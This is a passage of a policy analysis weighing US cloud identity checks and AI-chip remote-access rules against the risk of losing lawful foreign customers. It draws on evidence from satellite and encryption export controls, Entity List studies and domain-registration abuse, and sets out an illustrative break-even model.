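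The European substitute itself depended on the United States. SpaceNews reported that Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, abandoned its "ITAR-free" satellite line, saying the State Department was trying to bring every nut and bolt under its control. Investigators found that the company's most profitable "ITAR-free" model had always contained controlled American parts.

The satellite case supports the first three links for some customers, because licences caused delays, European satellites were good enough, and buyers such as Com Dev named the rule as their reason. It supports the fourth less strongly because the main winners were companies in allied countries, although those companies could sell to China when American ones could not.

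### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government also treated strong encryption as a weapon for much of the 1990s. American companies could generally export only products with short, weak keys, so Netscape made one web browser for Americans and a less secure one for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the export version's encryption in eight days using the computers at his workplace.

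Foreign programmers could easily make a substitute because the mathematics was public. Two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, wrote a free version of the system Netscape used, and anyone could download it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That year RSA, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired Young and Hudson.

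This is very good evidence for the second link but much weaker evidence for the third, because a count of products does not measure how many customers switched. Some foreign products also worked alongside American ones. For example, the German company Brokat sold banks software that added strong encryption to ordinary browsers, so the banks' customers could keep using Netscape.

US restrictions on encryption also failed to stop determined users while still affecting everyone else. A criminal could download strong encryption from abroad, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Limits on AI chips are harder to defeat this way because a data center can't be copied over the internet like software.

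### Companies under recent export controls

US companies need a licence to sell controlled products to a foreign company on the BIS Entity List, and BIS usually refuses it. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened when BIS put Chinese companies on this list or two similar ones. It compared the companies' American suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

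As BIS intended, the suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers. But they also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and began 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. They may have worried that these customers would resell the goods to a listed company, or that BIS would list them next.

In these cases the supplier stopped serving the customer, a possibility that the cloud industry's warnings mostly ignore. Satellite companies did the same. In the larger of the two surveys, 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting products that came under ITAR. A cloud provider facing large fines might also find it easier to close small foreign accounts than to check them. This caution supports the first link, because lawful customers lose service that the rule would have allowed.

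The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Compared with similar companies, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent. Their shares fell by 2.5 percent relative to the wider market in the weeks around a listing, a loss of about $130 billion in market value across 156 companies. That figure includes investors' guesses about future controls and does not measure lost sales. The listings date from 2010 to 2022. Nvidia would probably find new buyers more easily now because AI companies want so many chips.

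Chinese companies listed under US export controls replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones, so they had about as many suppliers as before. Existing suppliers from other countries also earned more. But the replacements may not have been as good. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that the revenue of listed companies fell by 58 percent and their employment by 33 percent compared with similar companies, though few seem to have come close to bankruptcy. A listing may also frighten away customers and lenders, so the loss of American products might explain only part of the fall.

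*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the EU's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly trade figures from 2017 to 2024 to compare products under US controls with similar products outside them. It also compares chips with the machines that make them.

| | US exports to China | Exports to China from other producing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Down 21 percent | No significant change on average |
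| Chip-making equipment | No significant change | Up 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year |

European and Japanese companies made close substitutes for American chip-making machines, and their governments did not restrict the relevant sales until 2023, so Chinese factories had time to buy them. For advanced chips, US rules also covered many products made abroad with American technology, and exports from Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, fell along with American exports. The second link therefore holds much better for equipment than for chips. Even for equipment, the figures do not support the third link, because American exports did not fall significantly. Much of the growth in other countries' equipment exports probably came from China's rush to build factories and stock up on machines.

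### The cost of moving to another cloud

Customers in these cases moved most readily when moving was cheap. For cloud customers, the cost varies enormously.

Moving data is usually the cheap part of switching cloud providers. At Amazon's list prices, sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of its cloud costs roughly $54,000, and since 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft have waived such charges for many customers who are leaving. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a petabyte in about nine days.

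Software costs much more to move. A company that rents plain servers can copy its programs to another provider with modest changes. But many companies also use their provider's own databases, access controls and analysis tools, which other providers do not offer in the same form. To switch, their engineers have to rewrite and test programs, and run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one. A customer may also lose a discount it got for promising to spend a certain amount over several years. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch providers each year.

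If tax evaders left most of their money in place when they could have moved it with a bank transfer, few established companies are likely to rebuild their computer systems to avoid showing a business registration. But a new customer has nothing to rebuild. The 2024 identity proposal put the check at sign-up, so any lost customers would mostly have been people who never opened an American account. Satellite makers lost business in a similar way, since buyers choose a supplier anew with each order.

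AI developers can also move easily. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 750 billion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in 20 minutes. If the new cloud also has Nvidia chips, the developer's programs should run with few changes. This helps explain how Chinese companies could move from American clouds to Malaysian ones within a few years. Moving to Huawei's chips is harder because it requires the software work at which DeepSeek failed.

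### Substitutes and gaps in coverage

Plain servers are like 1990s encryption in that many companies around the world sell nearly the same thing. Large AI clusters are more like the "ITAR-free" satellites, because even the clusters that French or Emirati companies rent out depend on American technology.

The two US rules also leave different gaps. The identity proposal applied only to US providers and their resellers, so customers could have avoided the checks by switching to a foreign provider, much as depositors can move money from a tax haven that has signed a treaty to one that hasn't. Governments reduced this problem in banking by adopting a common standard, but cloud identity checks still don't have one.

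The largest gap in the 2026 remote-access rule is in data centers in the United States. Similarly, American banks stayed outside the Common Reporting Standard while foreign deposits in the United States rose.

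## What do lost customers cost US security, and can rules be designed to lose fewer?

Whether losing a customer harms US security depends on who leaves and what the government wants to achieve. The government wants the rules to help it trace attackers, deny computing power to restricted customers, and see who trains large AI models. Keeping foreign customers also helps US security, because Washington has leverage over those who depend on US companies and their payments help fund US research.

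| Goal | A third-country customer leaves | A restricted customer leaves | A malicious user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing attackers | No effect | No effect, unless it also attacks others | Harder for police, perhaps easier for intelligence agencies |
| Denying computing power | No gain | Helps, unless it finds comparable chips | Little effect |
| Seeing who trains large models | Hurts if the customer trains one | Hurts | Little effect |
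| Keeping leverage | Hurts, but less if the new cloud uses US chips | Hurts | Little effect |
| Funding US research | Hurts in proportion to its spending | Hurts, and the money may go to Chinese rivals | Negligible |

The goals conflict most over restricted customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that the United States cannot take back a chip it has exported, while a cloud provider can suspend a customer at any time. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of US clouds, partly because they expected it to shrink the US share of the market while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. The 2026 remote-access rule reflects a different view. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as treating rented chips more like exported ones.

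Egan and Heim's argument works better for running models than for training them. The threat of being cut off is serious for a company that serves millions of users, because it needs chips every day. But once a company has finished training a model, it can download the model in minutes, and suspending its account after that achieves little.

A rule meant to show who trains large models can partly defeat its purpose if it drives developers to foreign providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks in the 2024 proposal but advised BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies adopted similar ones. Otherwise, they warned, developers with good and bad intentions alike would have a reason to rent outside the United States. Their warning deserves more weight than industry's because they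 wanted much of the rule to succeed.

Suppose ten foreign developers train large models on US clouds and three leave to avoid being reported. The government still learns about the other seven, more than it would without a reporting rule. But the three probably include the ones it most wanted to know about, and a US court can no longer order their provider to hand over records.

The claim that losing customers reduces research funding has the least evidence behind it. A hobbyist's $5 server pays for almost no research. A developer who spends $100 million pays for a good deal, but as long as AI chips are scarce, the provider can rent the same chips to another customer.

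### Where attackers go

Serious attackers will not give a cloud provider their real names. ITIF expected them to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. They can also break into a lawful customer's account, in which case the provider's records show the victim's name. ITIF doubted that identity checks would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

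Attackers who fail a check can also rent abroad, perhaps from a host that ignores American investigators. One reply is that driving them abroad would still help US security, because they would have to use servers that are worse or easier to watch.

Testimony from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), gives this reply some support. Breaking Defense (2021) reports that the SolarWinds attackers and the Chinese group behind a large attack on Microsoft's email software had both leased servers in US data centers. US law and policy forbid the NSA to operate on US networks. According to CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*, Nakasone told senators that foreign attackers knew they could use an American internet provider and leave before investigators had a warrant.

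An attacker who moves from Virginia to Amsterdam becomes a legitimate target for the NSA, though the agency cannot watch every foreign server. The FBI would usually prefer the attacker to stay in Virginia, where it can demand the provider's records, but Amsterdam is tolerable because the Dutch police cooperate. If the attacker moves to a Russian host, the FBI gets no help, and the case for the rule depends on what the NSA can see and whether the victim notices traffic from Russia.

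Domain names provide the best measurements of how identity rules affect abuse, because scammers need them in bulk and several registries have tightened their checks. For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a Chinese .cn domain for one yuan, about 15 US cents, with few documents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. In December 2009, the Chinese registry began requiring paper documents, and the lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan.

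In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) tracked the spammers through junk email and registration records. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering new .cn addresses. Over the next six weeks they used up their old ones and switched to Russian .ru addresses, which they were soon registering as fast as they had once registered .cn. The total volume of spam did not change. The price rise may have driven them away from .cn as much as the paperwork did.

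Denmark had more success, at least within its own borders. In November 2017, 3,075 .dk web shops were probable scams, almost 7 percent of all active .dk shops, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* by DIFO, which is responsible for .dk addresses. DIFO then made Danes prove their identity with the national electronic ID and assessed the risk of each foreign customer. By the following March, 475 suspected shops were left. After DIFO tightened the checks on foreigners again, the number fell to about 50, according to its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

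DIFO did not measure where the scammers went, but a later figure suggests that scams aimed at Danes continued under other domain endings. Punktum dk's *Rapport om sikkerhed på .dk* notes that only seven of more than 3,500 addresses on the telecom industry's block lists ended in .dk.

The two cases probably differ because a spammer does not care whether a link ends in .cn or .ru, while a fake Danish shop benefits from looking Danish. Most rented servers are easy to replace, like .cn addresses, because a criminal can send spam or store stolen files from almost anywhere. An American server is harder to replace for a spy who wants to blend in with ordinary American traffic.

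A broader study covers phishing sites, which trick people into revealing passwords. *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names, summarises a comparison of about 14,500 malicious domains with 15,400 harmless ones. Domain sellers that checked identity, delayed registration or vetted business customers had 63 percent less abuse. Tajalizadehkhoob's *INFERMAL*, a presentation of the same research, reports 70 percent less for sellers that confirmed an email address or phone number. If that holds for clouds, confirming an email address or phone number might achieve much of what a passport check would.

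These are correlations, and they compare sellers with one another. If a scammer avoids a strict seller and buys from a lax one, the strict seller looks effective even though phishing has not fallen. ICANN also notes that .cn still requires identity checks and is again among the most abused domain endings. Such a rule evidently does little if sellers accept false documents or apply it carelessly.

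Forcing criminals to move can still reduce harm for a while. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses of services that flood a victim's website with traffic for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for at most about six weeks. A second round in May 2023 made little difference.

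An identity check operates all the time, so its effect might last longer than that of a police raid. But the attack services suffered mainly because they lost customers, and a hacker who rents a server elsewhere doesn't depend on customers. The evidence suggests that for most abuse of rented servers, a large share of the harm would resume elsewhere.

### A break-even calculation

The numbers below illustrate how many lawful customers a rule could drive away before it did more harm than good, and how that limit depends on each assumption. They are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

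- M is the number of malicious accounts at US providers.
- q is the share of them that the checks stop.
- r is the share of the stopped accounts' harm that resumes elsewhere.
- H is the harm each malicious account does.
- N is the number of lawful foreign customers.
- d is the share of these customers who leave because of the rule.
- L is the security value lost when one of them leaves.

The gain is M × q × (1 − r) × H and the loss is N × d × L. Suppose US clouds have 500 malicious accounts (M) and the checks stop a fifth of them (q), or 100. If 60 percent of the harm from those 100 resumes elsewhere (r), the checks prevent as much harm as 40 accounts would do. If one malicious account does 50 times as much damage (H) as one departure (L), that gain offsets 2,000 departures. With 100,000 lawful foreign customers (N), the rule breaks even when 2 percent of them leave (d).

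The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Less favorable to the rule | Break-even | More favorable to the rule | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts (M) | 500 | 50 | 0.2% | 5,000 | 20% |
| Share stopped (q) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Share of harm resuming (r) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Lawful foreign customers (N) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 20% |
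| Harm per account relative to loss per departure (H/L) | 50 | 5 | 0.2% | 500 | 20% |

H/L matters most. It could plausibly be 5 or 500, and no survey can settle it, because people disagree about how much a foreign customer is worth to US security. M is also very uncertain, but only its ratio to N matters, and providers could estimate that by checking a random sample of accounts. The possible range of r is smaller, but small changes near 1 have a large effect. An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the break-even share, and if all the harm resumes, as it did with spam in 2010, the formula gives no gain.

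i2Coalition complained in 2024 that, three years after Trump's order, there was still no reliable data on which cloud services attackers used or how much harm they caused. In the terms of this calculation, M and H were missing. The complaint is fair, but i2Coalition didn't supply d or L either.

Using the average can also overstate the benefit of checks, because they are more likely to stop petty criminals than state hackers, who do more harm per account. Suppose 450 of the 500 accounts belong to petty criminals and each does as much damage as 10 departures, while the other 50 belong to state hackers and each does as much damage as 410. The average is still 50 departures per account. If the checks stop 99 of the criminals and one of the state hackers, they still stop a fifth of all accounts, but the break-even share falls from 2 percent to 0.56 percent.

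The loss also needs correcting, because it depends on where customers go. If nine out of ten customers who leave choose allied providers, and each of these moves causes a tenth of the loss of a move to a Chinese cloud, the average loss falls by about four-fifths. Together, the two corrections bring the break-even share back to about 3 percent.

The formula also leaves out tracing, the original purpose of the checks. In the starting example, 400 malicious accounts remain at US providers. If better records let investigators prevent even 5 percent of the harm from these accounts, that equals the harm from another 20 accounts, and the break-even share rises from 2 to 3 percent. A rule could then be worthwhile even if every attacker it drove out carried on elsewhere. But investigators lose the records of attackers who move abroad, and an account opened with a stolen passport may mislead them.

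It seems unlikely that 2 percent of lawful existing customers would leave. Fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers switch providers in a year for any reason, and most tax evaders left their deposits in place when havens began to share information. ICANN also says that the stricter checks did not appear to deter lawful buyers of domain names. New customers are harder to predict because they can choose a foreign provider without having to switch, and it would not be surprising if a rule put off 2 percent of them.

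The same reasoning applies to limits on computing power if r is the share of lost computing power that restricted customers replace. Huawei cannot meet demand even within China, so r is probably much lower for large AI clusters than for ordinary servers. The US can therefore justify losing a larger share of lawful customers to a limit on AI chips than to an identity check.

### Checking only the largest customers

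Egan and Heim proposed that US providers check only customers who use enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They suggested an initial threshold at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers who reached it would have to identify their directors and owners and explain what they wanted the chips for.

Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much computing a customer has used without looking at its data. An H100 running at full speed would take about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that BIS later chose for the AI Diffusion Rule. At 40 percent of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take 70 million hours, or 8,000 chips running for a year. A provider that doesn't know how close to full speed its customer runs the chips would have to use the 28-million-hour figure. Egan and Heim suggested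 warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that a check could begin before the customer crossed it.

They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. A company that wants thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, who already look into whether it can pay. A check that takes a week or two would hardly delay such a deal.

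In 2023 Egan and Heim expected their threshold to cover only a handful of models. They also expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate it would grow 8 to 64 times in three years, so a threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover developers far behind the leaders. The government would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only a handful of models. But better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it.

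A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably apply to no more than a few dozen foreign customers of US clouds today. Few companies can afford a training run of that size, and many of them own their chips. If fifty customers were covered and all of them left, the loss would be 0.05 percent of the 100,000 customers in the example above, a fortieth of the 2 percent at which the rule broke even.

That comparison makes the threshold look better than it is, because these customers spend far more than the average one. If each of the 50 spends $100 million a year, together they pay $5 billion. If the others pay an average of $500 a month, they pay about $600 million a year in total. Losing six of the 50 would then cost as much revenue as losing everyone else. A threshold spares nearly all customers a check, but most of the revenue still depends on the large customers being willing to stay.

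It also gives up the original purpose of the 2021 order, because a hacker who rents one small server will never come near the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest customers. That would make the light checks more useful as a first filter, but it would bring back the objections of small web hosts.

Some developers would try to stay below the threshold by splitting their work. Bank customers split their transactions in the same way when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Feldgoise and Dohmen note that developers can already spread training across data centers and may be able to spread it across several providers. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim mention a technique, private set intersection, that shows two companies which customers they share without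 revealing the rest, though antitrust law might be an obstacle.

Another gap is harder to close because attackers can download good models for free instead of training their own. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that criminals had already used Meta's Llama 2 and that BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor training more than use.

### Exempting careful providers

ITIF criticized the exemptions in the 2024 proposal, which BIS could revoke. It wanted clear, lasting exemptions for providers with good security and extra duties for those that tolerated abuse. The think tank IST began a study of how providers might qualify for exemptions, including by joining a consortium.

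Customers of the exempt providers would notice no change, so few would leave. If the largest clouds qualified for the exemption, nearly all lawful foreign customers would avoid the identity checks. But investigators would have no verified identity for an attacker who used an exempt provider, and the big clouds would gain an advantage over small hosts that could not afford a security team.

The design would also depend on what counts as good security. ICANN reports that suspending phishing sites quickly did little to reduce the number of criminals a seller attracted, since a phishing campaign can succeed within hours. An exemption for providers that respond quickly to complaints would therefore reward a practice that does little to deter criminals. Sellers whose systems let customers register domains or open accounts automatically had about five times as much abuse, other things being equal.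 A cloud provider could vet only the customers who want to open accounts automatically. A Kenyan bank that needs one account would not face the check, but a legitimate reseller that opens hundreds would.

The 2024 proposal left out US providers' foreign subsidiaries, so any customer, including an attacker, could have avoided the identity check by renting from one of them. The money would have stayed with the American parent company.

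### Letting customers reveal less

Some customers would object less to a check if it revealed less about them. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power it has used, without reading the customer's code or data. This partly answers ITIF's objection that cloud companies generally cannot see what their customers do.

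Without access to a customer's files, a provider can answer only broad questions about the customer's work. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the provider cannot check what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. They hoped that "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to keep a customer's data hidden even from the provider, could one day let customers prove such facts without showing their files. Both this and preventing customers from disguising one kind of work as another would require more research.

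Identity checks could also reveal less. ITIF worried that passport scans would attract hackers. Denmark avoided the problem for its citizens by using electronic IDs, and ICANN's study discussed the EU's digital identity system as a possible model. With such a system, a French customer could prove her identity in seconds without sending a passport. Customers from countries without electronic IDs would still have to send documents, and criminals can steal electronic credentials too.

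None of this helps with customers who do not want the US government to know that they are training a model, because even a report with few details would reveal it.

### Common rules among allies

Spammers could move from .cn to .ru in 2010 because Russia did not yet have a rule like China's. Russia was due to introduce one on 1 April, and Krebs on Security (2010) expected the spammers to move on to another country. Each country that adopts such a rule leaves one fewer destination for the people the rule is meant to stop and for lawful customers who want to avoid the paperwork.

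Common rules are therefore the only one of these designs that clearly both raises the break-even share and reduces the number of customers who leave. If they cut the share of harm resuming elsewhere from 60 to 30 percent, the break-even share in the starting example would rise from 2 to 3.5 percent. Fewer customers would leave because a German or Japanese provider would ask the same questions. Heim and colleagues wrote that the success of their scheme depended on other countries adopting it, and Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy would move to places with looser rules.

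Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes standards that members write into their own laws, and it lists countries that fall short so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Egan and Heim recommended starting with Europe, which they estimated had about a quarter of the world's data centers, and Japan.

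Coordinating with allies would take time and require compromise, because they would want a say in the rules. Many Europeans would suspect that the real purpose was to protect American cloud companies. China would not join, so the customers who still left would be more likely to end up on Chinese clouds, much as tax evaders moved money to the least cooperative havens. Waiting for allies also means having no rule in the meantime. Feldgoise and Dohmen accepted that delay for AI reports but not for identity checks, which they wanted BIS to introduce first and improve with the providers' help.

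Egan and Heim noted that the United States could ultimately threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate. The threat would be credible for large AI clusters, because those outside China almost always need American chips. It would do little about the small, ordinary servers that hackers rent, because any host can run those without advanced AI chips.
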